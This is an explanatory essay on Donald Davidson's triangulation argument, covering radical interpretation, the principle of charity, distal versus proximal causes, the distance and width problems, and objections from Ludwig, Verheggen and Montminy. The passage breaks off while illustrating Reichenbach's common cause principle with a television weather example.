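# Triangulation: whether shared causes in the world can fix what words mean

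## Why what a speaker says does not reveal belief and meaning separately

Triangulation, in philosophy, is a thesis about how words and thoughts come to be about things in the world. Donald Davidson (1917–2003), an American philosopher of language, mind and action, developed it in essays from 1982 on. In a passage quoted in James's *Triangulating Triangulation*, he used the name for a "three-way relation among two speakers and a common world", in which two creatures respond to one object and each also responds to the other's response. Davidson held that in the most basic cases this relation gives words and thoughts their content. Content is what a thought or sentence is about and says, which allows it to be true or false.

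The thesis grew out of a problem Davidson took over from his teacher W. V. O. Quine, whom he met at Harvard in 1939–40. When a neighbour says that it is raining, a listener who knows English learns what the neighbour believes. A foreigner who doesn't know English, but who can see the rain and assumes that the neighbour sees it too, learns something about English. Quine and Davidson asked what a listener could work out without already knowing either the speaker's language or the speaker's beliefs.

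### Starting from nothing

In *Word and Object* (1960) Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai!". The linguist would have said "Lo, a rabbit!" in his place, so she tentatively pairs the two sentences. Quine called this radical translation, and it produces a manual that matches sentences of one language with sentences of another.

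Davidson's version, radical interpretation, is the task of working out what a speaker means and believes from scratch, using only observable behaviour and circumstances. According to Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, the interpreter wants a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence of the language is true, built up from a finite stock of words and rules, which is more than a manual provides. She also uses the ordinary vocabulary of belief and desire, which Quine avoided, because she is trying to make sense of a whole person who acts for reasons, not only of that person's speech.

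The interpreter's evidence consists of sentences that people hold true, that is, accept as true. She can often detect this acceptance before she knows what a sentence means, because a speaker volunteers it or nods when she says it to him. But Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, point out that holding true is already a semantic attitude, so the evidence already involves the notions that the project is meant to clarify. Davidson assumed that more primitive behaviour would reveal this attitude. An interpreter in the field would have to tell sincere assent from politeness, play and lying before she had any data.

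Grant him the assumption, and the work goes as follows. The example comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, where K is the name of the unknown language:

1. A speaker of K holds "Gavagai!" true on Saturday at noon, and a rabbit is visible to him on Saturday at noon.
2. Many such observations support a generalisation: a speaker of K holds "Gavagai!" true at a given time if and only if a rabbit is visible to him at that time.
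3. The interpreter concludes that "Gavagai!", in the mouth of a K-speaker, is true if and only if a rabbit is visible to him at that time.

The step from the first line to the second is ordinary induction, with the usual risks. The step from the second to the third is of a different kind, because the second line is about what people accept and the third is about what would make them right. People often accept false sentences.

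### One observation, two unknowns

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, states the difficulty with a speaker named Karla. Suppose an interpreter has established, as a regularity that will also hold in new cases, that

other things being equal, Karla holds sentence *s* true if and only if *p*,

where *p* is some condition in her surroundings. The interpreter still does not know what Karla believes, and she does not know what *s* means. Karla's acceptance of *s* results from two things together. If she believes that *p*, and knows that *s* means that *p*, then she holds *s* true. But other combinations have the same result.

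The interpreter has observed that Karla holds *s* true exactly when *p* is the case. For any condition *q*, this is what would happen if *s* meant that *q* and Karla believed that *q* exactly when *p* was the case. Suppose *p* is that a rabbit is passing. Perhaps *s* means that a rabbit is passing, and Karla is right each time. Perhaps it means that a hare is passing, and Karla mistakes rabbits for hares. Or perhaps it means that a dead ancestor is passing, and Karla's religion holds that ancestors return as rabbits. Seeing more rabbits would not help the interpreter choose among these, because Karla would assent to *s* at every rabbit on all three interpretations. Showing her a real hare would add evidence, but only by replacing *p* with a more complicated condition, such as "a rabbit or a hare is passing", and many combinations of belief and meaning would fit the new observations too.

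Davidson described holding true as a "vector of two forces", meaning and belief. A listener who knows only which sentences a speaker holds true is like a navigator who knows only a boat's course over the ground, which many combinations of heading and current could produce. Different pairs of belief and meaning likewise fit the same evidence, and philosophers call this underdetermination. A listener who knew either one could work out the other, as the neighbour's listeners did.

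### Charity

An interpreter can't work out both what a speaker believes and what the speaker's words mean from what the speaker says alone, so she needs a further constraint. Davidson used the principle of charity, which requires her to assume that the speaker is largely right about the surroundings and largely consistent. He later called these two parts correspondence and coherence.

Correspondence lets the interpreter start without already knowing what Karla believes or what her words mean. If Karla's beliefs about her surroundings are mostly true, then most of the times she believes that *q*, *q* is the case. The simplest way to secure this is to let *q* be *p*. The interpreter can then treat the condition that accompanies Karla's acceptance of *s* as both the content of her belief and the meaning of her sentence, and tentatively move from the second line of the list above to the third.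 This gives the interpreter one theorem that her theory should yield. She then looks for axioms about individual words that would yield it, uses them to predict what Karla will accept next, and revises the theory.

Sentences are logically related, so the interpreter can find structure in them by assuming coherence, meaning that speakers reason more or less logically. If people accept a certain compound sentence only when they accept both of its halves, the word that joins them is a good candidate for "and". Without that assumption, the pattern would not be evidence of what the word means.

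The name "charity" is a little misleading, because the principle has nothing to do with generosity. Davidson claimed that where an interpreter can find no consistency in a creature's behaviour, there is nothing to interpret. Charity also doesn't require the interpreter to agree with everything the speaker says. The presumptions of consistency and truth can conflict, since an interpreter can sometimes make Karla more reasonable overall by taking her to be mistaken about some things. For example, someone who has only ever seen hares might use her word for hares when she sees her first rabbit. Her mistake is understandable, and an interpreter who knows her history will recognise it as a mistake. The presumption of truth is strongest for sentences about what is in plain view, because speakers have more ways to go reasonably wrong about things further from observation.

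The fact that interpreters need the rule of charity does not show that the rule is true. Davidson answered that being largely right about one's surroundings is part of being a speaker, and he concluded that nobody who has a language could be wrong about most things around them. Ludwig objects that even with charity, several incompatible theories will fit everything the interpreter could ever observe. She can often choose between finding Karla mistaken and giving Karla's words another meaning. She can also start from a different correlation, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts (Quine's example). If radical interpretation cannot settle on one answer even with charity, it is a much weaker argument to say that we must accept charity because interpretation would otherwise fail.

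Davidson replied that the surviving theories all capture the same facts, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius do. This reply seems more convincing for some of the remaining choices between theories than for others. A formula converts one temperature scale into the other without losing any facts, but a theory on which Karla keeps mistaking rabbits for hares and one on which she is right about rabbits appear to differ on whether she made a mistake.

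### The cow, the eye and the hidden rabbit

Under the principle of correspondence, the interpreter looks at what goes along with a speaker's assent. Many things do, and Quine and Davidson disagreed about which of them matters. Suppose a woman looks over a gate, sees a cow and thinks "There's a cow". Light from the cow forms a pattern on her retina, nerves fire, and a belief results. The cow is the distal cause of her thought, the thing in the world that sets off the response. The pattern on her retina is the proximal stimulus. Davidson held that she can think about cows even when there are none in the field because cows have typically caused thoughts of this type in her.

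That makes Davidson an externalist: he holds that the content of thoughts depends partly on the thinker's relations to things outside them, so a creature with the same internal physical states in a radically different environment would have different thoughts. Externalists commonly stress either the physical surroundings or the linguistic community. In *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, Verheggen (2018) finds Davidson distinctive in holding that physical surroundings can help determine content only with the help of other people. She traces the origins of this view to radical interpretation.

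Quine officially took the other side. Vilardo (2022), in *Between the Proximal and the Distal*, quotes his claim that when a linguist pairs "Gavagai" with "Rabbit", it is "stimulations that must be made to match, not animals". He reasoned that a good counterfeit would prompt the same assent as a rabbit, and that a real rabbit in poor light might prompt none. Each view gives a test for whether two speakers' sentences have the same meaning. On Quine's proximal theory, they do if the same patterns of stimulation prompt the speakers to assent and dissent, while on Davidson's distal theory, they do if the same objects and events prompt them.

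The proximal test faces the problem that no two people share nerve endings. Quine recognised this, and in 1965 he called it absurd to suppose that their receptors match. Davidson raised a further objection, which Greimann (2005) summarises. If sensory stimulation fixed meaning completely, a linguist could interpret a speaker correctly and still find him massively in error, because the same stimulation might have quite different causes for each of them. She would then have reason to wonder whether she was wrong too, since the speaker's beliefs fit everything he sensed.

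Quine moved toward Davidson's view, or claimed that he had never held the one Davidson attributed to him. In *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism*, Bergström quotes him as saying that his position in semantics was "as distal as" Davidson's, since his observation sentences dealt with the outside world. By 1996 Quine no longer required speakers to share stimulation. He appealed instead to natural selection, which has given human beings similar standards for which things look alike. Vilardo thinks that Davidson's criticism was one of the main causes of the change.

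The distal theory has difficulties too. Bergström observes that yesterday's rain and today's rain are different events, so "It's raining" would seem to change its meaning overnight if its meaning depended on the particular cause. Tying meaning to kinds of event would avoid this, but then someone has to say which kind. *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity* (James 2016) recounts a more telling case, which the philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal put to Davidson in conversation. A linguist suspects that "Gavagai" means that a rabbit is there. She can see a rabbit, but a tree hides it from the native speaker, so when she asks "Gavagai?" he says no. If she matches his answers with the animals present, his dissent counts against a translation that is in fact correct. If she keeps the translation and insists on agreement, she must credit him with a belief he lacks, that a rabbit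 is there.

Quine has no such trouble. The tree stimulates the native speaker's eyes, and the linguist counts that pattern among the stimulations that prompt dissent from "Gavagai". Davidson conceded that giving up proximal stimuli had made error a problem for him, and that an interpreter who only maximises agreement cannot handle it. The three-step example above avoids this problem because it refers to a rabbit *visible to him*. Those words bring the speaker's perception back into the account, which was Føllesdal's point. The account still need not refer to his nerve endings, because whether a tree stands between a man and a rabbit is a public fact, which the linguist can check by walking round the tree.

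Davidson came to think that when two creatures usually react together and one day do not, the idea of getting something wrong could first arise from the mismatch. He called this mismatch "the entering wedge for correction". He regarded the dispute over retinas and rabbits as a minor corollary of a deeper one about whether knowledge rests on private experience at all.

On Davidson's side of that dispute, the world that speaker and interpreter share must do what Karla's words could not, and narrow the possible pairs of belief and meaning to one, or nearly one. The same requirement applies to machines. A language model trained only on text has many sentences that people have put forward, but any *p* it could pair with them comes only in the form of more sentences. A system with a camera has pixel values, but these are proximal stimuli, and the cow that causes them is still outside the system.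 Does access to the shared world supply the constraint that is missing in Karla's case, and would it do the same for a machine?

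## Davidson's triangulation argument, premise by premise

Davidson thought that the world supplies the missing constraint, but only for creatures who share it with one another. He never devoted an essay to the claim. James, who has traced its history, finds that Davidson usually sketched triangulation at the end of a paper on another subject and never used the phrase "triangulation argument", which is now standard among commentators. Every numbered version of the argument is therefore a commentator's reconstruction, and the reconstructions differ.

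Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, collected most of the relevant essays and recorded where he had first given each of them.

| Essay | First given | First published | What Davidson does there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Rational Animals" | 1981 | 1982 | Compares getting the idea of objective truth with judging distance from two places |
| "The Conditions of Thought" | 1988 | 1989 | Describes the three-way relation in detail for the first time |
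| "The Second Person" | 1989 | 1992 | Locates the cause of a child's responses to a table |
| "Epistemology Externalized" | 1989 | 1991 | Asks which of a thought's many causes it is about |
| "Three Varieties of Knowledge" | 1991 | 1991 | Places that cause where two people's lines meet |
| "The Emergence of Thought" | 1993 | 1997 | Distinguishes the distance of a cause from its width |
| "Externalisms" | 1996 | 2001 | Separates reacting together from reacting to each other |

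The example of the child and the table in "The Second Person" probably goes back to 1988, earlier than the essay's publication date suggests. It appears near the end of the essay, where Davidson reused about four pages from "The Conditions of Thought". He recommended "Three Varieties of Knowledge" to readers who wanted an overview.

The first detailed description of triangulation came seven years after the first published mention. James thinks that two ideas from those years gave it its later form. The first is that, in central cases, the cause of a belief gives the belief its content. The second is that communication needs no shared conventions, as Davidson came to think. A speaker intends a listener to take his words in a certain way, and her reaction lets him know whether she has. Combined, these ideas give us a speaker who wants to be taken to mean the very thing that is causing his belief,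 and a listener who shows him whether she has understood.

In *Externalisms*, Davidson recalls once suggesting that the content of an observation sentence is its "common cause", meaning the cause common to one speaker's many utterances of it. Quine asked him which cause that was. Davidson thought he was right to ask, and says in a footnote that he had "not yet appreciated the importance of the social element". In the later essays, the common cause is instead one shared by two creatures.

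### The man bolted to the earth

A surveyor who wants to know how far away a tower is measures a baseline on the ground and takes the angle to the tower from each end. If the baseline has length *b* and the angles are α and β, the tower's distance from the baseline is

*d* = *b* / (cot α + cot β).

If the baseline is 100 metres and both angles are 80 degrees, the tower is about 284 metres from the baseline. With only one angle, she knows the line the tower is on but not how far along it the tower is.

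In "Rational Animals" Davidson imagines himself bolted to the earth. He would know the direction of many objects but not their distance, and he could not give content to the question of where they were. If he could move, he could triangulate by comparing views from two places. He claims that our sense of objectivity comes from another sort of triangulation, which requires two creatures, with language as the baseline between them.

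In the essay, Davidson argues that only creatures with language think. As Ludwig sets out the argument, any thought requires a background of beliefs, having a belief requires having the concept of belief, and having that concept requires language. The analogy supports the last of these steps. Someone who believes he has a coin in his pocket, and is surprised to find none, learns that what he believed and what was in his pocket were separate things. Davidson thought people come to grasp this separation by talking to others who see the same world differently. He offered the analogy in place of a proof, and in 2001 he still said his case for tying thought to language was nothing like a demonstration.

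The two parties in this analogy already have beliefs and a language in which to compare them. The comparison gives them the idea that things are a certain way whatever either of them thinks. Many critics have asked why the other point of view has to belong to another person.

### Which cause is the thought about?

From "The Conditions of Thought" on, Davidson also uses triangulation to help settle what a particular thought is about. On his view, the woman at the gate can think about cows because cows have typically caused such thoughts in her. But in "Epistemology Externalized" he noticed that many other things have typically caused them too, including events at her eyes and events before there were any cows. He answered in "Three Varieties of Knowledge" that it takes "two points of view" to give a thought's cause a location.

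In outline, the argument is this:

1. What a basic thought is about depends on what has typically caused thoughts of that type.
2. When a creature responds to its surroundings alone, its responses have many typical causes, and nothing makes one of them the thing the responses are about.
3. When two creatures respond to the same thing, and also to each other's responses, one cause stands out: the one where the causal lines leading to each of them meet.
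4. Nothing short of such interaction singles out a cause.
5. So only a creature that has interacted in this way with another can have thoughts about its surroundings, or words that mean anything.

The first premise is externalism about perception, applied to the sentences a child learns earliest, such as Davidson's examples "Mama", "Doggie", "Red" and "Fire". It holds that what typically causes a speaker to use these sentences helps determine what they mean. Because the causes need only be typical, a speaker can say "cow" at a horse, or with no animal about, and still mean cow. The philosopher Tyler Burge defended a similar view, on which the "normal" cause of a perceptual belief gives its content. Davidson agreed with much of it, but complained that Burge had not explained how to identify the normal cause, which could be the stimulation of nerve endings or, at the other extreme, the big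 bang.

Short statements of the argument tend to leave out the fourth premise. Without it, one could conclude at most that interaction is one way of giving thoughts content. Ludwig's eleven-step reconstruction goes straight from the failure of the single creature and the success of the pair to the conclusion that the pair is essential. But a creature could also belong to a crowd whose members all respond alike and ignore one another. Davidson addressed this case by pointing out that all the sunflowers in a field turn to face the sun, which doesn't show that they have concepts. He says much less about the view that natural selection has already settled what a frog is snapping at. Someone who holds that view could accept every other premise and reject the conclusion.

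The conclusion is that some of a speaker's words must have got their meaning through triangulation at some point in her history. She can then use those words to explain others, so she doesn't have to triangulate on every kind of thing she talks about. Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, allows that a person could mean table by "table" without ever having triangulated on tables.

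### Distance and width

In "The Emergence of Thought" Davidson called the cause of a lone creature's responses "doubly indeterminate". One uncertainty, the distance problem, is which link in the chain of causes a response is about. The chain that ends with the woman saying "cow" passes through her eyes and nerves, and it also runs backwards from the cow to its parents and beyond. In "The Second Person" Davidson wrote that the solipsist's world "can be of any size", meaning that nothing in a lone creature's responses shows whether it is responding to things across a field or to things at its skin.

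Even if we knew that the response was about something standing in the field, we would still have to settle how much of the total cause, or which aspect of it, is relevant to meaning. This is the width problem, which Verheggen calls the aspect problem. The woman may be responding to a cow, to something brown, to a hide, or to anything with roughly a cow's outline.

Davidson's best illustration is a creature that says "cow" whenever it sees a cow or a good model of one. The creature may have the concept of a cow and be fooled by the model, or it may have a wider concept that covers both and be right every time. Davidson points out that there is nothing wrong with the wider concept. Telling cows from other things takes only a "thoughtless disposition", and so does treating cows and models alike. We need to explain how a creature could *mistake* a model for a cow, which it can do only if it has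 the narrower concept.

Scientific words raise the same issue. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth where the stuff in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He concluded that the inhabitants' word "water" differed in meaning from ours even in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. Davidson replied that he did not see why sameness of microstructure had to be the similarity that mattered. Verheggen thinks Putnam could skip the question of typical causes because he assumed the world is already divided into the kinds that words pick out.

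A child says "table" loudly, in a whisper, and with his mouth full. To group the causes of these responses together, we must already have grouped the responses, and any two sounds are alike in some ways and different in others. Davidson accepted that if there were no answer to how the responses and their causes should be grouped, it would make no sense to take the child's sounds as expressing thoughts.

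### A child, a teacher and a table

Davidson's central case in "The Second Person" is a child learning to talk from adults. He locates the stimulus "where the lines from child to table and us to table converge". We can go through the lesson slowly, keeping each person's evidence separate.

Suppose that over some weeks a teacher points at tables and says "table", and a child starts to say it too. The teacher sees the table, sees the child look at it and hears the sound he makes, but she does not see his retina. Tables seem alike to her, and so do the child's responses on different days, so she can correlate the sound with the presence of a table in front of him.

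The child sees the table, hears the teacher's word and sees her nod. If he is built much as she is, tables look alike to him and her utterances of the word sound alike. He can then correlate that sound with the presence of a table. When he hears her say "table" in the next room, he expects a table there.

Perception now connects each of them to the table and to the other person, and each has associated the other's reactions with tables. This is the complete triangle as Davidson describes it in "Externalisms". The light entering the child's eyes, the pattern on his retina and the firing of his nerves all help to cause his response, but not the teacher's, because different light enters her eyes. The table helps to cause both responses, so it is a better candidate for what they are both responding to than anything closer to either of them. But some more distant causes, such as the carpenter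 who made the table, also contribute to both responses, and critics have pressed this point hard.

The two people do not have to respond in the same way. In Davidson's description, one creature may run while the other cowers, or one may say "Cow" and the other "Vache". Each only has to respond as it has before. This fits his wider view of language. Hossein Khani, in *Davidson's Wittgenstein*, explains that for Davidson speakers need not follow their community's usage, or even their own past usage. Their success depends only on whether they are understood as they intended.

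Suppose the child says "table" at a wide bench and the teacher shakes her head. The child had come to expect their reactions to match, and here they don't. In "The Emergence of Thought" Davidson traces the possibility of error to occasional failures of this kind. He did not think the child grasps the error at once. Hossein Khani quotes his remark that early in such learning "error has no point for the learner", and Davidson held that where error has no point there is no concept or thought either. In the first lessons, then, the teacher can say that the child is responding to tables, but the child does not yet think about them.

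This explains why Davidson called the learner's situation a "meaning baptism". He held that the lesson gives the child's word a meaning it did not have before, whereas on the usual picture the teacher passes on a meaning she already has. According to James, the child acquires a new language modelled on the teacher's, in which the tables of the early lessons serve as the standard for later uses. How the child gets from reactions to thoughts remains unclear. Davidson wrote in 2001 that we have no vocabulary for describing the early stages of this change.

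### Triangulation without language

Animals that have no language can form a triangle. Davidson describes two individuals who each hide behind a tree whenever they see a lion. If they can see each other, each can associate the lion with the other's hiding. After enough repetitions, one may hide when it sees the other hide, without having seen a lion. Suppose a tree partly blocks the view, and one of them reacts to a lion as it usually reacts to a gazelle. An onlooker can say that this individual has made a mistake, but Davidson did not claim that either of the two could think so. He wrote that his "little skit" indicated only the sort of conditions in which the idea of error could arise.

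This is primitive triangulation, in which creatures react to something in their surroundings and to one another's reactions to it, with or without language. "Externalisms" uses lionesses to show what this contributes. When Davidson watches one lioness stalk a gazelle, he decides that she is after the gazelle based on what catches his own attention. If another lioness joins the hunt, he can look for what causes both animals to change direction, so he depends less on what he happens to notice. But only he can tell when the lionesses react together and when they don't, until they cooperate and each watches both the gazelle and the other lioness.

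Davidson thought that such a triangle settles the distance problem. The lionesses are responding to something out on the plain and not to stimulation of their own eyes. The triangle does not settle the width problem, because both lionesses could be responding to a gazelle, to prey, or to something that runs. He therefore held that the triangle is necessary for thought but not sufficient.

Linguistic triangulation takes place between creatures who respond to each other in speech. Verheggen gives three examples from Davidson. A child who already knows that he can be wrong talks with his teacher about the things around them. Two adults with no common language try to understand each other, which is the task of radical interpretation. Two people who mostly understand each other may still need to point at something to settle what one of them means by a word. Any of these people can say which feature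 of the object matters ("No, I meant the colour"), which the lionesses cannot do.

Further reactions would only make the child's disposition more selective, though a sceptic might argue that they could replace words. If the teacher shakes her head whenever the child says "table" at a brown chair, he will soon stop responding to brownness. But the question about the fake cow would come up again at the next borderline case, where we could say either that he was mistaken or that he had a slightly different concept.

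### Verheggen's reading

Verheggen disagrees with Davidson about the usefulness of primitive triangulation. She thinks the distance problem is not really a problem, since we can rightly describe even a solitary animal as reacting to things around it. On her reading, the argument depends almost entirely on the width problem, which only speakers can deal with.

Verheggen starts from the claim that causes do not come already sorted into kinds. Any collection of causes has endless properties in common, so the speaker must help determine which of them count as similar. But if treating two things as similar were enough to make them similar, the speaker could never be wrong, and her word would have no conditions of correct use. So she needs to distinguish what seems similar to her from what is similar. People who talk to each other can come to make this distinction, because they can disagree about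 something in front of them and settle the matter without relying merely on what either of them says. Verheggen argues that a person who had always been alone could not do this, which is one of the most disputed claims about triangulation.

If the reasoning works, it connects Davidson's two uses of triangulation, because a speaker needs the idea of objective truth to give her words determinate meanings, and she acquires both through the same conversations. Most commentators have treated the origin of that idea and the fixing of content as separate topics. Verheggen admits that Davidson never made the connection explicit, so this part of the argument is to a considerable degree hers.

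Verheggen also thinks that the later essays continue the earlier work. In her view, reflection on radical interpretation shows that the causes of basic utterances help to determine what they mean, and triangulation shows how one cause rather than another comes to do so. Kathrin Glüer, whom she cites as an opponent, regards the radical interpreter as a mere "dramatic device", to be dropped after the thought experiment. If Glüer is right, a speaker need only be someone whom others could interpret, whereas if Verheggen is right, a speaker must at some time have actually talked with somebody. Verheggen points out that an interpreter who only watched could not solve the width problem, and that Davidson himself called radical interpretation an instance of triangulation.

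The textual evidence for Verheggen's reading seems mixed. In 1991 Davidson wrote that he had insisted for some thirty years that causes determine the contents of our most basic sentences, which supports her on the role of causes. But her claim that his externalism had always been social fits badly with his footnote about the common cause, where he says he had once had a single speaker in mind. Davidson seems to have added the other person later, to repair a gap that Quine had pointed out.

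According to Verheggen, none of this reduces meaning to causes. She gives necessary conditions for meaning table by "table". The speaker must have taken part in many conversations about things in the shared surroundings, usually including tables, and some of these must have involved disagreements through which she came to see that things may not be as they appear. But no list of such conversations, described without saying what anyone meant, would be sufficient for her to mean table. Verheggen accepts that this account is circular, since we can understand how speakers settle the meanings of their words only if we already think of them as speaking a language. She denies that the circle is vicious, because the conditions still rule out a speaker who has never talked with anyone.

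Ludwig expects more of the argument. He agrees that Davidson did not aim to reduce meaning to anything else, but he thinks Davidson was committed to the view that non-semantic facts, which a neutral observer could describe without mentioning thoughts or meanings, are enough to determine what people think and mean. If so, comparing the behaviour of a solitary individual with that of a pair should reveal something in the pair's behaviour that fixes what their words are about. Verheggen replies that a neutral observer who cannot join the conversation is no better able to interpret the pair than to interpret the solitary individual, and that we can describe how meanings become fixed only from inside a conversation.

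This reply protects the argument from Ludwig's test, but it makes the triangle less attractive. The lines meeting at a table seemed to show how a cause gets singled out. On Verheggen's reading, they contribute very little to this, and the speakers single out the cause by agreeing on which features matter. She grants that her account may not be "altogether satisfying".

### What the triangle adds to charity

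The principle of charity lets an interpreter take the condition *p* that accompanies Karla's acceptance of a sentence as the sentence's meaning. But many conditions accompany her acceptance. Whenever a rabbit is in view, there is also a certain pattern on Karla's retina. Charity alone gives no reason to prefer the rabbit, since Karla would be just as right if her sentence were about the pattern. Triangulation supplies a reason, because the interpreter responds to the rabbit too, and she and Karla can each notice how the other responds to it, whereas neither can observe the other's retina.

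Triangulation also helps to explain why the principle of charity might be true as well as useful to interpreters. If basic beliefs get their content from the shared causes that produce them, a speaker's basic beliefs will mostly be true, whether or not anyone interprets them charitably. Davidson already held this view in the early 1980s, when he could appeal only to the causes of the speaker's own beliefs. His later essays give a reason for counting cows and rabbits as the relevant causes.

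Triangulation still depends on an assumption much like charity. The teacher can correlate the child's sounds with tables only because she finds tables similar to one another, and likewise the child's sounds, and she has to assume that the child finds tables similar too. Davidson acknowledged this in "Epistemology Externalized", where he wrote that it is "we who class cow appearances together", and that we do so because of how we are constructed. James regards these inborn standards of similarity as fundamental to triangulation and criticizes commentators for ignoring them. Ludwig replies that the assumption is reasonable for other human beings but empirical, and that nothing in the nature of thought guarantees that every thinker would find the same things similar.

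The other half of charity, the presumption that people are largely consistent, also remains necessary. Suppose the interpreter and Karla have both watched many rabbits go by, and each has noticed the other's reactions. The interpreter can be confident that Karla's sentence is about the animal hopping across the grass. But she still can't tell whether Karla thinks of it as a rabbit or as an ancestor who has returned in that form, because both interpretations put the same creature at the corner of the triangle. To choose between them, the interpreter has to find out what else Karla says, for instance whether she would cook a rabbit or thinks that rabbits remember her, and then assume that Karla's answers make sense together.

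## Which common cause is the one a word is about

Davidson's argument requires that two people's responses single out one cause, as the teacher's and the child's responses are supposed to single out the table. But the carpenter who made the table also helped to cause both responses, and so did the tree that supplied the wood. Davidson needs a reason for choosing the table over these other shared causes.

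### Two people watching the news

Ludwig presses this point with two people who make the same exclamation while watching the news on television. The picture on the screen causes both exclamations, and so does every earlier link in the chain. In an old set, an electron beam lights up the screen, a signal drives the beam, and the signal comes by cable or radio from a studio that is reporting events around the world. Davidson had complained that a lone creature's responses have too many typical causes, including whatever causes cows to exist. Ludwig replies that the complaint applies equally to a pair. Television makes the other causes easy to notice because people built the chain and know its links, but he thinks every common cause has earlier ones behind it.

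Ludwig doesn't see why comparing many occasions should reveal the right cause as the only one present every time. If the two people watch the news every night, a picture, a signal and a studio are all present every night. There also isn't a single causal chain to follow back. Whatever helped to cause an exclamation must lie in its past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached it. To trace one chain through that region, we have to treat everything else in it as background, and a different choice of background gives a different chain.

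### Sorting causes and sorting responses

Even if we settled on one link, such as the table, we would still face the width problem. Suppose the child usually says "table" when he sees a table, and also when he sees a packing case with a cloth over it. As with the creature that says "cow" at model cows, we could say either that packing cases sometimes fool him or that his word stands for a wider kind made up of tables and cloth-covered packing cases.

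A rough law connects this wider kind with the child's response, even though the kind looks like an arbitrary mix to us. Ludwig argues that this is all the observable facts require. If we have to work out a creature's categories from its behaviour, we can't assume they are the ones we find natural. A teacher helps rule out the wider kind only if she responds differently to packing cases. If the cloth fools her too, the wider kind fits both their responses as well as it fitted the child's.

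Ludwig finds the same problem with responses. The two viewers both exclaim "Good heavens!", one more quietly and a moment later. We count this as the same response because the words are the same, but both exclamations are also louder than a murmur, and both were made on a sofa. The words are correlated with startling news, while loud sounds in general are also correlated with sneezes and spilt tea. Davidson had raised this difficulty about a lone child, and a second person only adds a second set of responses to sort.

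In practice we sort causes and responses by what strikes us as similar. Ludwig agrees that this is how people interpret each other, but he argues that Davidson isn't entitled to rely on it. As Ludwig reads him, Davidson thought the facts available to an outside observer were enough to fix meaning. What strikes us as similar is a fact about our own minds, and we did not learn it by watching ourselves from outside. If interpreters need to know it, the facts available to an outside observer are not enough.

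### Bananas and banana stimulations

Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, concedes more to Davidson but still concludes that triangulation does not solve the distance problem. He imagines a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone all his life until he meets Friday. Both men say "banana" when they see one. Montminy accepts that the banana causes both utterances, while the light reaching Robinson's eyes causes only Robinson's. But we know this because we see the whole triangle from outside, whereas Robinson and Friday have only their own words and thoughts. If Robinson says that he and Friday are responding to a common cause, his phrase "common cause" needs interpreting as much as his word "banana" does.

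Montminy then constructs an interpretation on which Robinson always talks about stimulations. A banana stimulation is one that a banana is disposed to produce and that could in principle affect one of our senses. By definition, there is no banana stimulation without a banana. The reverse also holds, because even a banana in a block of concrete is disposed to produce stimulations that could reach us. So "There is a banana" is true in the same circumstances whether "banana" stands for the fruit or the stimulation.

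Since a stimulation can't be ripe, Montminy reinterprets the other words in longer sentences too. If "is ripe" means "is a stimulation originating from a ripe thing", then "This banana is ripe" is again true exactly when it should be. The translation of "Friday is responding to this banana" is long, but it works in the same way.

One reply is that we take ourselves to be talking about fruit, so charity requires us to take Robinson to be talking about fruit too. Another is that an interpreter should prefer the simpler and more natural reading. Montminy says that either reply would show at most that Robinson's "banana" matches ours, not what ours refers to. He also denies that the stimulation reading gives Robinson a more complicated mind. On both readings, Robinson is disposed to accept the same sentences in the same circumstances, and Montminy thinks these dispositions are all there is to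 describe.

Montminy isn't troubled by this result. "'Banana' refers to bananas" is true on both readings, and he thinks the ambiguity is tolerable, just as Davidson tolerated the fact that "rabbit" might refer to undetached rabbit parts. Ludwig explains why Davidson can't give this reply. If the ambiguity is harmless when there are two speakers, it should be harmless when there is only one, yet Davidson denied that a lone creature has thoughts partly because of this ambiguity. Montminy accepts that the ambiguity gives us no reason to deny that the solitary Robinson thinks.

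Montminy seems to be right that nothing in the triangle excludes his reading. But Robinson is right or mistaken in the same cases on both of Montminy's readings, which in this respect are like Fahrenheit and Celsius. With other pairs of readings, whether he is mistaken depends on which one is correct. Robinson's "banana" might refer to any stimulation that would get him to say "banana", including light from a piece of wax fruit. Montminy notes that Robinson would then be right every time, whereas on the ordinary reading he is mistaken about the wax fruit. Triangulation has to decide between readings like these if it is to separate belief from meaning.

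### The last common cause

Ludwig's earlier common causes would not be a problem if we had a rule for ranking them. Føllesdal, who had put the case of the hidden rabbit to Davidson, found such a rule in Davidson's work. In a passage that James quotes, Føllesdal says that for Davidson an expression relates to "the last common cause in the two infinite causal chains" that lead to the teacher's and the learner's sense organs. This rules out the carpenter and the studio, because the table and the screen come after them and also affect both people.

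Davidson once wrote of "the nearest mutual cause of the joint reaction". Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, objects that in the television case this picks out the light in front of the screen. One could answer that different rays reach each viewer, so the nearest mutual cause is the glowing surface of the screen, but the viewers weren't exclaiming about that either.

To see what the rule would choose in general, we need a precise test for a last common cause. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach supplied one in *The Direction of Time* (1956), which appeared after his death. If two guests at a dinner fall ill on the same night more often than chance would predict, they may have eaten the same bad fish. Reichenbach's principle, in the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* gives, concerns two simultaneous events A and B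 for which

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).

He proposed that there is then an earlier common cause C, which makes each of the events more probable and for which

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C),

with a matching equation for the cases where C is absent. The vertical bar means "given". C is then said to screen off A from B. Once we know whether the fish was bad, hearing that one guest is ill tells us nothing more about the other.

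The last cause that two people's reports share should screen off one report from the other, because everything after it happens to each person separately. An earlier cause usually won't, because anything that goes wrong between it and the last shared cause affects both reports.

Ludwig gives no numbers for his example, so these are invented to illustrate the test. Two people watch a weather broadcast and each says whether it is raining. It rains half the time, and the screen matches the weather 80% of the time. Each viewer's report matches the screen 90% of the time, and the viewers' errors are independent of each other.

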